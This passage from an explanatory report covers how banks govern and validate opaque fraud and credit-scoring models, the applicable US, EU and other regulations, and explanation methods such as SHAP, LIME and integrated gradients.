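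The argument for the other reading is that the agencies excluded these models because the technology is new and changing quickly, and pretrained transaction networks are new too. Since the text doesn't settle the question, a bank is safest applying the guidance to the scorer and recording why. It loses little, because the agencies expect the bank's own risk management to determine the controls even for excluded systems.

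In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The request would be a good place for banks to ask for a definition.

### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The American Banker article argues that the agencies were right to remove rules that didn't fit language models but took a risk by putting nothing in their place. The OCC's November framework fills part of this gap for the banks the OCC supervises.

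The OCC uses "Super Intelligence" to mean the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The change of name follows an executive order. Examiners can inspect the technologies but not their promise, so in practice the term means AI and includes ordinary fraud models. In most writing about AI, superintelligence means a machine far more capable than any human.

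The framework is narrower than this definition suggests. The OCC says it applies more to generative and agentic systems, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest. The framework creates no new requirements, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the OCC also tells examiners that it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

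Its main principle is that controls should depend on the consequences of failure and how much authority the bank has handed over, not on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2 wouldn't count the rules in that agent as a model, so a bank that lists only its "models" could leave out one of its riskiest systems.

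The OCC gives four illustrative risk tiers. Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools that people fully control and that don't expose customer or financial data, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). Tier 1 covers critical uses, in which a system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or the bank's finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC puts real-time credit decisions in Tier 1. Tier 2 includes AI-assisted underwriting, in which a person presumably still makes the decision, and messages that an agent sends to customers unprompted.

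To place a use in a tier, a bank would consider whether it can reverse the decision, how sensitive the data are, what systems the AI can reach, who supplied it and how explainable it is. Legal 500 describes explainability as whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that is good enough for legal duties, such as telling an applicant why the bank refused a loan. Opacity therefore still affects the rating, even though sophistication isn't supposed to. The OCC sets no formula for weighing these factors and no fixed list of controls for each tier.

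The test for explainability is useful beyond the framework because it depends on what the explanation is for. A lender may have to give applicants reasons, while an analyst may only want to know which alert to open first, so an opaque model might pass the test for the analyst's purpose but not for the lender's.

The OCC distinguishes two forms of human control, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. A human on the loop watches the system while it runs and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

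The first arrangement is of little use for card fraud scoring, because nobody can approve a decision within Antom's limit of 250 milliseconds. Staff can watch decline rates and switch the model off, but they can't help a customer whose payment it has just refused. A bank should describe this as human-on-the-loop control and not claim that people review the decisions.

The OCC also warns against nominal human review. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* stresses that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject what the system proposes. A bank can't fairly move a system to a lower tier by hiring someone to approve 2,000 proposals a day without assessing them.

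Full human review is expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an employee of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable cost of running a bank's AI customer-service agent. The estimate covers one kind of agent, but it suggests why banks will be tempted to count light supervision as full review.

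### What examiners are asking

Examiners began asking about these matters before the OCC published its framework. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 13 October, describes written and verbal questions from all three federal agencies. The agencies ask what limits a bank puts on AI agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions, how it would shut an agent down, and whether it uses models developed in China.

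The questions go to small and mid-size banks as well as large ones, so a bank with less than $30 billion in assets can't assume its AI will escape attention. Most of the questions concern agents and advanced models, but a bank that couldn't say who may switch off its fraud model, or couldn't reconstruct last month's scores, would also have trouble answering them.

The report relies on unnamed sources, and the agencies declined to comment. Those sources say regulators were still gathering information and not yet telling lenders what to do. Euro zone supervisors have been asking banks to map their use of AI, including AI from suppliers, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said some firms still had significant gaps.

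### The European Union and other jurisdictions

Unlike SR 26-2, the EU's AI Act lists the uses it treats as high-risk. Annex III includes AI systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", but excludes those "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

In this wording, "natural persons" means human beings, so a model that scores companies for credit isn't covered, though one that scores a sole trader may be. The wording doesn't mention neural networks, so a simple model could also be high-risk if the system counts as AI under the Act. The exemption depends on what the system is used for. If a bank adapts one foundation model to both fraud detection and consumer credit scoring, the fraud use is exempt and the credit use is high-risk, even though most of the weights are the same.

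The Act allows high-risk systems but requires, among other things, technical documentation, records of the system's operation, human oversight, and enough transparency for the firm using the system to interpret its output. A lender could try to meet these requirements with an opaque model, but it would find the transparency requirement difficult.

The EU has also postponed these duties. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, they apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

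The table shows how the US and EU texts might apply to the same bank's systems, assuming that generative pretraining alone doesn't make a scoring network "generative".

| System | SR 26-2 | OCC framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that scores card payments for fraud | Covered | Less relevant | Exempt from the high-risk class for credit scoring |
| Network that scores consumers for credit | Covered | Less relevant, but the OCC rates real-time credit decisions as critical | High-risk |
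| Network that scores companies for credit | Covered | Less relevant | Outside the high-risk class for credit scoring |
| Network that flags possible money laundering | Covered | Less relevant | Not named among the high-risk uses |
| Agent that releases fraud holds | Excluded | Covered, and likely to get close attention | Not named among the high-risk uses |

Elsewhere, supervisors mostly set principles for models in general. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published its principles in 2023. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the PRA lists lack of explainability among the things that make a model complex, which leads to more scrutiny rather than a ban. The PRA also expects model users to understand a model's merits and limitations.

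Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) went further in the 2023 draft of its guideline, where it expected validators to make sure the people concerned could understand a model. OSFI published the final guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) asks firms to match their controls to their risk exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use, according to the Business Times article on its AI risk guidelines. Under its older principles, MAS also expects firms to let customers ask about AI-driven decisions and appeal against them.

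These authorities differ most visibly over models that a bank buys and can't fully inspect. Under the old 2011 guidance, US banks could rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output changes). Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm doesn't fully understand it. Read literally, that would rule out most purchased neural networks, and perhaps many in-house ones if the same standard applied to them.

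SR 26-2 is closer to the old US position than to the UAE's. The agencies recognise that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still expect the bank to understand the model's design and keep checking its results.

### Would a readable model do?

None of the US or EU rules above requires a bank to choose the most interpretable model that works. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes a stricter rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody would be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performed equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring firms that sell opaque models to report how well interpretable ones do on the same task.

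She argues that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model in every case, because if it did, the firm could use the explanation instead. The explanation must therefore sometimes be wrong, and the person reading it usually can't tell when. She also denies that simple models always have to be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex models often perform about the same on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as income or the number of missed payments, after careful preparation of the data.

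Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept much of her criticism of explanations. They cite her work and warn that explanations can be inaccurate, change drastically after a small change in the inputs, or seem plausible but mislead. Unlike her, they conclude that supervisors may need to let firms use complex models that perform better, even when nobody can explain them well, if there are adequate safeguards. This would be a limited waiver of the usual expectation that a firm can explain its models.

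For models that calculate a bank's required capital, they suggest limiting complex AI to certain types of risk or applying an output floor. A floor stops the model from reducing required capital below a set level, however low its risk estimate is. The supervisor doesn't need to understand the model to know that the floor will hold. A card issuer could do something similar by capping the number of payments that a new fraud model may decline in a day.

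They also summarise options from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that lie between a ban and a waiver. An insurer could make decisions with a simple model and use a complex one only to challenge that model's decisions. It could also use the complex model but require explanation tools alongside it, or have it refer unfamiliar cases to a person. Banks could use any of these options too.

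A rule that models must make intuitive sense can also lead a bank to reject accurate results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Dutch regulators who observed that AI can produce results that aren't intuitive but turn out to estimate credit risk better than traditional models.

#### What the comparisons show

The disagreement depends partly on how much less accurate a readable model is. The firms' results in the previous section don't show this, because Ant and Nubank compared their networks with other opaque models, mainly boosted trees. A bank can't learn from these tests whether a good scorecard would have been accurate enough.

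The readable model most often suggested for this kind of work is the generalised additive model. It computes

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each f is a curve for one input. The curve for the payment amount might rise steeply up to five times the customer's usual spending and then flatten out. Anyone can look at the curve, read off how much the amount added to a particular score, and notice if the shape is silly. In the basic form, that contribution doesn't depend on the other inputs.

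*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) describes a contest held by FICO, the credit-scoring company, in which teams had to build an opaque credit model and explain it. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and reported about the same accuracy.

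Neural networks don't have a clear lead over boosted trees on this kind of data either. In *Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2021), Gunnarsson and colleagues tested both on several credit datasets, and XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted trees, did best. The deeper networks did no better than shallower ones and took much more computing power to build.

All three works support Rudin for conventional credit scoring, where each applicant is described by a row of meaningful numbers. They show little about networks that process a long history of payments in order, the kind banks now want to use. These networks have outperformed boosted trees, narrowly in predicting credit default at Nubank and by much more in detecting card fraud at Ant.

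An additive model would struggle with the three payment attempts that Antom has to recognise. It can add a few points for a new card and a few more for a new device, but the basic formula can't express the danger of the combination. A developer could add an input that counts the different cards tried from one address in ten minutes, and the model would then be both readable and effective. But somebody has to think of that input first, and of another when the fraudsters change their method.

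An opaque network can help with this. If its scores repeatedly differ from the additive model's on a group of payments, analysts can study those payments and try to describe what they have in common. A readable model may then gain some of the network's advantage. How much is hard to predict, since hand-built inputs mattered far more at Visa than at Ant.

A bank can measure the gap on its own data by giving both models the same payments and the same intervention budget, provided it has put as much work into the additive model as into the network. In an invented example, 1,000 out of a million payments are fraudulent, and the additive model catches 250 of them while the network catches 298. If the average fraud costs £150, the network saves an extra £7,200 per million payments. A bank with 200 million payments a year would gain £1.44 million, which may well pay for a larger validation team.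 A bank with five million would gain £36,000 and should probably keep the readable additive model.

Whether to allow a waiver depends on how quickly errors come to light and how easily they can be put right, as well as on the accuracy gap. Fraud is a relatively good case for a waiver, because chargebacks show within weeks or months whether the model works, and a customer whose payment is wrongly refused can often pay another way. A wrongly refused mortgage is harder to put right. The lender also doesn't learn whether the refused applicant would have repaid, so it has less evidence to make up for the missing explanation. The case for Rudin's rule is therefore stronger in credit, where the evidence also suggests that following it sacrifices less accuracy.

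A waiver for "superior performance" would need a standard of proof. The evidence could range from a randomised test on live payments, like Ant's, to a chart in a vendor's marketing material. If a supervisor accepted marketing material as proof, almost any model would qualify.

Finally, even an additive model can be unreadable. With 400 inputs, many of them closely related, nobody could keep track of the curves. The bank would have to limit the number of inputs and use ones its staff understand.

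#### A simple model on top of embeddings

Some firms fit a simple weighted sum to a network's embeddings, as Revolut does when it wants a quick result. On paper this looks like a scorecard:

score = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

The bank can print every weight and show exactly how much each term added to the score. But each e is a number from an embedding and has no set meaning, so knowing that term 317 added 0.04 doesn't help an analyst, a customer or a judge.

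The separate contributions aren't even unique. Suppose that an embedding has two numbers, e₁ = 2 and e₂ = 1, with weights 0.3 and −0.1. The contributions are 0.6 and −0.1, and the score is 0.5. Now replace the two numbers with their sum, 3, and their difference, 1. Weights of 0.1 and 0.2 give contributions of 0.3 and 0.2, so the score is again 0.5, and the two versions give the same score for every other payment too. But the second contribution lowers the score in the first version and raises it in the second. Since neither version is more correct than the other, a bank can't treat the signs or sizes of these contributions as reasons for the score.

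Inputs such as income don't have this problem in practice, because people have a reason to measure income and no reason to measure income plus age. The formula applied to the embeddings is easy to read, but all the difficulty is in the network that produced them. A validator who sees "logistic regression" or "linear model" in a bank's inventory should therefore check the model's inputs before giving it a low complexity rating.

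A better design is to have the network produce numbers with a clear meaning and build the scorecard from those. Slope's network forecasts when a borrower's customers will pay, so a lender could award points for a high chance of payment within 30 days. An underwriter would understand that item even without knowing how the network made the forecast.

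## Testing a model whose reasoning cannot be read

A validator can't follow an opaque model's reasoning, so they must judge it by how it scores real and altered payments. They start with tests on past data, because these put no customer at risk, and finish with a small live trial. The challenger in the table is a second model, often a simpler one, that scores the same payments for comparison.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
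|---|---|---|
| Payments from a later period than the training data | Whether the patterns the model relies on lasted that long | Whether they will last another year |
| A challenger | How much the opaque model adds | Whether both models share a mistake |
| Changed inputs | Scores that jump or move in a senseless direction | Responses to combinations nobody tried |
| Rare conditions | Weak spots that the validator thought to look for | Weak spots that nobody thought of |
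| Live scoring without acting | Whether the model works on live data, and how much fraud it would have caught | How customers and fraudsters react to refusals |
| Limited live trial | The effect on losses and customers | Events too rare to happen during the trial |

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. The Federal Reserve accepts use before validation in some cases, such as when a business need is urgent, if the bank takes suitable precautions like limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

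### Later payments, leakage and late chargebacks

If a developer tests a model on a random fifth of several months of payments, the results will often overstate how well it detects fraud. Payments made by one gang in the same week end up in both the training and the test data, so the model is tested on a gang it has already seen. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) compared random tests with tests in time order. For card fraud, the random tests overstated ROC-AUC by 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 payments, but by 0.013 on the full set of about 284,000.

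Data leakage occurs when a model's training or test data contain information it won't have when it scores a real payment. Suppose a bank adds each card's status to its records of past payments but takes the status from today's database. Cards that owners have since reported stolen show up as "cancelled", so the model seems to catch nearly all fraud in testing. In use it catches far less, because nobody has cancelled the cards yet. This mistake is much harder to see in a neural network than on a scorecard, where somebody would notice that "cancelled" earns 90 points.

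*Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025), a review of research on card fraud, found many studies that rescaled their data or generated artificial frauds before separating training payments from test payments. Manual review can miss such errors. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes automated tests, run on simulated payments, that check whether each input uses only information available at the time. The tests found defects that earlier review had missed.

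Pretraining can also leak information from the test period into the model. A bank might split its labelled cases by date but pretrain the network on histories that run into the test period. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a payment-history encoder at Ant, avoids this by ending the pretraining histories on 1 March 2026, before any of its test periods.

The labels also arrive late. Visa gives cardholders 120 days to dispute frauds such as payments with counterfeit cards, according to ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024). For Ant's payments from April and May 2026, 65.5% of the fraud reports known by late October had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 85.7% within 60 days and 98.3% within 120. If a model's true precision is 6%, a validator who measures it after 30 days would get about 3.9%, because frauds not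 yet reported are counted as false alarms.

A validator can wait four months for nearly complete labels, or test sooner and correct for the missing ones. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud models at Stripe, describes leaving 60 days between the newest data and the model's launch. If fraud were reported at the same speed as at Ant, about 14% of the reports for the newest payments would still be missing after that gap.

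### Measuring performance when fraud is rare

Accuracy, the share of payments a model classifies correctly, is almost useless for judging a fraud model. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) uses a public dataset with 492 frauds among 284,807 card payments. A model that approved every one of these payments would be 99.83% accurate but catch no fraud.

ROC-AUC can also mislead, because it is partly based on the false-positive rate, the share of honest payments that a model flags. If a million payments include 1,000 frauds, a false-positive rate of only 1% still produces 9,990 false alarms. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) therefore treats ROC-AUC as unreliable for operational use when about one payment in a thousand is bad.

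*An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026), however, notes that earlier studies often found ROC-AUC more stable than accuracy when bad cases are rare. The two views are compatible. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the fraud rate, so it can help compare a model's ranking across markets, but for the same reason it doesn't show how many honest customers a bank will stop.

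Ant's results show how much the choice of measure can matter. One version of its history encoder had a ROC-AUC of 93.35% and caught 17.21% of frauds at a 0.5% budget. Another had a lower ROC-AUC of 91.63% but caught 28.44%. A bank choosing by ROC-AUC would have picked the first version, which caught about two-fifths fewer frauds. Ant trained each version only once, but the gap in recall is more than three times the standard deviation that Han and colleagues report between training runs of the better version.

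A validator should therefore measure recall at the budget the firm will use. For money laundering, the equivalent is recall among the alerts investigators have time to read. Recall by value, the share of stolen money the model catches, is also useful to measure, because a model can catch many £10 frauds and miss one of £50,000. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated automatic approval on public data. In one set of card payments, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

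Recall depends only on how a model ranks payments. Calibration is a separate matter. In a calibrated model, about 91% of the payments that score 0.91 are fraudulent. Many fraud models aren't calibrated, partly because developers often give the rare frauds extra weight in training. Ant gives frauds and honest payments equal total weight when it fine-tunes its encoder. If fraud makes up 0.1% of real payments, a score of 0.91 from an otherwise perfect model trained this way means

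odds of fraud = (0.91 ÷ 0.09) × (0.001 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 0.01

or about a 1% chance of fraud. On a £150 payment, the expected loss is then £1.50. A bank that read the score as a probability would put it at £136.50 and might refuse a payment it should approve. To check calibration, a validator can group payments by score and compare each group's average score with its actual fraud rate. Rescaling the scores can fix poor calibration without changing the ranking.

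### Challengers, changed inputs and rare conditions

When the challenger and the opaque model get different results on the same payments and budget, the validator has to check whether the difference could be due to chance. Payments on the same day tend to resemble one another, so treating each as separate evidence makes the result look too certain. To avoid this, *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) draws random sets of whole days from the test period a thousand times and measures how much the difference between the models varies.

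To test sensitivity, a validator might take an approved payment of £40 and raise the amount in small steps while keeping everything else the same. If the score jumps from 0.20 to 0.95 between £99 and £100, something is probably wrong. The cause may simply be that the model sorts amounts into bands. Nubank's model, for example, uses 21 bands, so a few pence can move a payment into a different one.

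The same increase may have a different effect on another customer's payment, so the validator has to repeat the test on many payments. The validator still cannot test every combination of inputs, because twenty inputs with ten possible values each have 10²⁰ combinations. Some altered payments could not occur in practice, such as one to a French shop with a Japanese address, and the model's response to them means little.

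To check rare conditions, the validator can test groups of payments separately or simulate a failure, for example by blanking the device field as if a data feed had broken. New customers are a good group to test. Among the small merchants that Ant serves, 76.9% of test payments came from users with no payment history, but the other 23.1% carried 85.5% of the fraud risk. A model that relies on payment history could therefore do well overall while being almost useless for new customers.

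Small groups give weak evidence, however. If a group contains five frauds and the model catches three, its true recall could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

### Live scoring and a limited trial

Scoring live payments without acting on the scores reveals problems that past data can hide, such as inputs that arrive too late for the model to use. If the old system keeps blocking payments during the test, the validator won't learn whether those payments were fraudulent. Ant avoided this problem in the first stage of its card trial, when none of the models intervened.

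In the live trial, the firm assigns a small, random share of payments to the new model and keeps the old one ready to take over. Random assignment lets the firm measure the effect on losses without understanding the model, but the estimate may still be imprecise. *TRIDENT-Seq*, by Han and colleagues, also reports the results of the Antom trial and adds the missing margin of error. The 28.28% reduction in the chargeback rate has a 95% interval of 10.69% to 42.38%, so the true reduction could be as small as about 11%.

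A validator should also establish which model a trial tested. *TRIDENT-Seq* credits these results to a history encoder with 93 million weights, while the Antom paper credits them to a system with about 7 billion. Anyone relying on the trial would need to ask Ant which model scored the payments.

### Fraud labels that blocking hides

A bank eventually learns whether a payment it approved was fraudulent, but it usually doesn't learn this about a payment it blocked. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Stripe tells its merchants that they cannot know which blocked payments would have been fraudulent. Complaints help only a little, because many honest customers use another card instead of complaining.

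Selective labels make a challenger model hard to test, because nobody knows whether it was right to approve a payment that the current model blocked. They also leave later models with worse training data. Manapat describes training a new model with the same method a year after the first one launched and getting much worse results. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so the new training data lacked many of the clearest examples of fraud.

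*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) studies insurers that investigate only the claims with the highest predicted risk of fraud. In the paper's simulations, estimates based on those claims could stay wrong no matter how many claims the insurer investigated. Choosing claims partly at random avoided the problem.

#### Releasing a random sample

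The most direct solution is to let a few flagged payments through at random. Suppose a model flags 5,000 payments. The bank releases 100 of them, blocks the rest and waits for chargebacks, and 6 of the 100 prove fraudulent. The estimate for all 5,000 is

5,000 × 6 ÷ 100 = 300 frauds

Because the sample is so small, the true fraud rate among flagged payments could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2% to 12.6% (a 95% interval), or roughly 110 to 630 frauds.

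The bank can now also estimate recall. If it knows of 700 frauds among the payments the model didn't flag, recall is about 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, but could be anywhere from 14% to 47%. If the bank instead released 400 flagged payments and found 24 frauds, its estimate of the number of frauds among all flagged payments would narrow to between roughly 195 and 440. That range is about half as wide, but the bank would have to let through four times as much fraud to get it.

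The choice has to be random. If analysts release the 100 payments that look safest, the result applies only to payments that look safe.

Manapat suggests releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. A released payment that had a 20% chance of release counts as five payments, and one that had a 5% chance counts as twenty. Stripe found that very low chances can distort the estimate, because a single released payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000. Ten attempts by one person to use a stolen card are not ten separate cases, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole session.

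#### Cost and ethics

If the average fraud costs £150, releasing the 100 payments loses £900 to fraud and lets 94 honest customers complete their purchases. Manapat imagines a risk team approving $10,000 a month for such deliberate losses.

The person whose card a thief used didn't agree to take part in the test, and the shop may end up paying for the fraud. The bank or payment company should at least cover the loss in full, since it released the payment for its own benefit. Even a full refund doesn't make up for the harm to a cardholder who has gone a week without rent money.

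Blocking every suspicious payment also harms people, though less visibly. A bank that never checks its false alarms may go on refusing thousands of honest customers without finding out. The case for releasing a suspicious payment seems strong for a £20 card payment but weak for a £20,000 transfer that the bank can't reverse. A bank might also exclude customers it knows to be vulnerable, and it must exclude any payment that the law requires it to stop. The estimate then covers only the payments that were eligible for release. Tocker notes that product or regulatory limits often rule out control groups of this kind altogether.

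Statistical substitutes avoid the extra fraud but are less reliable. Tocker's preferred method compares each blocked payment with the ten approved payments closest to it in predicted risk. On the public card data, its estimates of the fraud rate among blocked payments were off by 3.3 percentage points on average. In simulations where the prediction formula was wrong, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 76% of the time.

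*SR-Fraud* (2026) inferred the missing labels in a replay of past payments. Measured with those labels, its new policy appeared to raise recall by 12.3 points, compared with 15.0 points using the true labels. The inferred labels were good enough for choosing which type of payment to release, since the true labels led to the same choice, but they can't show whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent.

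### Unequal errors across groups

A fraud model may stop honest customers' payments more often in one group than in another. To check for this, a bank has to know which group each customer belongs to and which of the stopped payments were honest.

Banks know their customers' ages but may not hold data on ethnicity or religion. A common workaround is to estimate group membership from surname and address. Suppose half the people with a customer's surname belong to a minority, and members of that minority are three times as likely as other people to live in the customer's neighbourhood. The address raises the odds that the customer belongs to the minority from 1:1 to 3:1, or a 75% chance. The bank then counts three-quarters of the customer's payments towards the minority and the rest towards everyone else.

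These estimates can blur or distort real differences, and the bank must first check that the law allows it to make them. Alternatively, customers could volunteer the information, or an outside body could hold it and give the bank only group totals.

Finding out which stopped payments were honest requires another experiment, usually a larger one, that releases a random sample of them. If a minority group accounts for 10% of flagged payments, a random release of 100 will include only about ten from that group, far too few to compare error rates between groups.

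Without such an experiment, error rates that are equal in testing may not stay equal in real use. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) simulated a fraud system with selective labels and set separate thresholds for an older and a younger group so that both had the same false-positive rate on the validation data. The rates in production could differ from those measured in validation.

Even with perfect data, a bank can't equalise every error rate across groups with different rates of fraud. Suppose fraud makes up 0.1% of one group's payments and 0.2% of another's, and the model has 30% recall and a 0.47% false-positive rate in both. Its precision is then 6% in the first group and 11% in the second, so a flagged customer in the first group is more likely to be honest. The false-positive rate is probably the best measure for blocked payments, because it shows how likely an honest customer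 is to be refused.

Ethnicity and religion can still affect a model's output after they are removed from its inputs. Donations to a mosque, regular transfers to Nigeria or purchases from a kosher butcher can act as proxies, meaning inputs that indirectly reveal group membership. A network that reads shop names can learn these patterns even if nobody created an input for religion.

The validator can look for proxies by fitting a simple model to predict group membership from the embeddings. If the predictions are accurate, the embeddings contain that information, though the fraud score may not use it. A more direct test is to replace a kosher butcher in a customer's history with another butcher, keep the amount and time the same, and see whether the score changes.

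If the bank finds a gap, it can look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. The developer trains many versions with different inputs, weights and random starting points, and the validator compares them. In an invented example, one version catches 30% of fraud but stops 0.9% of honest payments from a minority and 0.42% from everyone else. Another catches 29.5% of fraud and stops 0.6% of honest payments from the minority and 0.46% from everyone else. The bank would have trouble justifying the first version. It should confirm the result on data from a later period, because the best of many versions may have done well partly by chance.

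### Testing a vendor's model from its outputs

Most of these tests require only submitting payments and reading the scores, so a bank can also run them on a model it has bought. It can measure recall at the number of alerts it can review, check calibration, compare results across groups, run a release experiment and build a simple challenger model.

Testing a vendor's model on old payments can be misleading. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* says that the company's risk score uses hundreds of factors and data from across its network of businesses, and that the model takes in feedback when somebody marks a payment as fraudulent. If a bank submits last March's payments to a system like this today, the vendor may already know which cards were stolen. This leakage, which the bank can't see, would make the results look excellent. The vendor should either score the old payments with the model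 and data it had in March, or score new payments while the bank waits for the outcomes.

A buyer should also check that it is testing the right model. According to Stripe's documentation, some of its risk controls use more specialised models than the ones that produce the risk score.

If a bank tests the model with ten altered copies of one payment, the copies can look like an attack on the card and raise the score. The bank should therefore send them to a test system that doesn't store earlier requests. Submitting an identical payment twice shows whether the score is stable. If it changes, the vendor may have updated the model or the data behind it, and the bank needs to know which.

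A bank that buys a model can't tell from its outputs alone what data the vendor trained it on or whether it depends on a signal that will soon disappear. Good results on the bank's own customers don't show how the model would perform in a country where the bank has no customers.

### Payments unlike those in the tests

All these tests rely on payments that somebody has collected or invented. Deng proves that past labels can't, on their own, guarantee a model's current error rate. Two banks could have identical records up to this morning, even if every payment the model approves today is honest at one bank and fraudulent at the other. Any test based on those records would give the same result for both banks, and so be wrong for at least one.

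A bank therefore has to assume some limit on how fast fraud can change, and the limit it chooses can make a large difference. Deng simulated a system that approved payments automatically only when recent random checks showed that the risk was low enough. On one public dataset, the system could handle 84.4% of payments if Deng assumed that fraud risk was stable. The share fell to 5.4% when Deng allowed for the risk to rise each day by 2.5% of the permitted maximum. The checks were about 15 days old on average, so this allowance used up more than a third of the permitted risk.

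Even if nothing changes, showing that a risk is very low takes many cases. If the checks find no fraud at all, the number a bank needs is

n = log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

where α is the highest acceptable fraud rate and δ the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. With δ at 5%, a bank needs 149 clean checks to show that fraud is below 2% of approved payments, but 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

Watching for unusual inputs doesn't fully solve the problem either. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated several kinds of change in payment data. Checks that used no fraud labels always detected a change in the mix of payments. But when different payments became fraudulent and the inputs looked the same as before, the checks missed the change. Fraudsters who copy ordinary shopping habits could cause this kind of change.

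The validator should record which countries, amounts, customer types and dates the tests covered, so that the bank can send payments outside that range to a person or a simpler rule. For example, tests on purchases people made themselves do not show how well a model handles purchases an AI agent makes for them.

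## Explaining a single score

Tests on thousands of payments can show how often a model is wrong, but not why it gave one payment a score of 0.91. For that, firms use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its score. Most of these methods produce attributions, which divide the score among the inputs. Others produce counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the inputs that would have altered the decision.

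### How the main methods work

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payout is the difference between the payment's score and the score of a baseline, such as a typical payment. Imagine starting from the baseline and switching its inputs to the real payment's values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. For input i out of n inputs, the result is

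φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The term v(S) is the score when the model is given only the inputs in S.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), applies this idea to predictive models. Twenty inputs can be combined in more than a million ways, so software usually estimates the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes methods that sample some of the combinations, as well as shortcuts for particular types of model.

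The hard part is calculating v(S), because a network can't score a payment with a blank amount, so something has to stand in for every input outside S. The developer can take the missing values from one fixed baseline payment, average the scores over values from a sample of other payments, or use only values that tend to occur together with the inputs in S. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, point out that ignoring the connections between inputs gives the same answer as accounting for them only when the inputs are independent. Two products advertised as using SHAP can therefore give different explanations of the same score.

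LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, makes many altered copies of a payment and has the model score them. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, that imitates the model f near the original payment. In its basic form it minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z is an altered copy and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The weights in g are the explanation.

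Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline payment x′ to the real payment x and adds up how sensitive the score is to each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ] dα

The fraction inside the integral is the rate at which the score changes with input i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real payment. As with Shapley values, the results for all the inputs add up to the difference between the payment's score and the baseline's. The method needs a model whose score changes smoothly, so Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, rule it out for tree ensembles.

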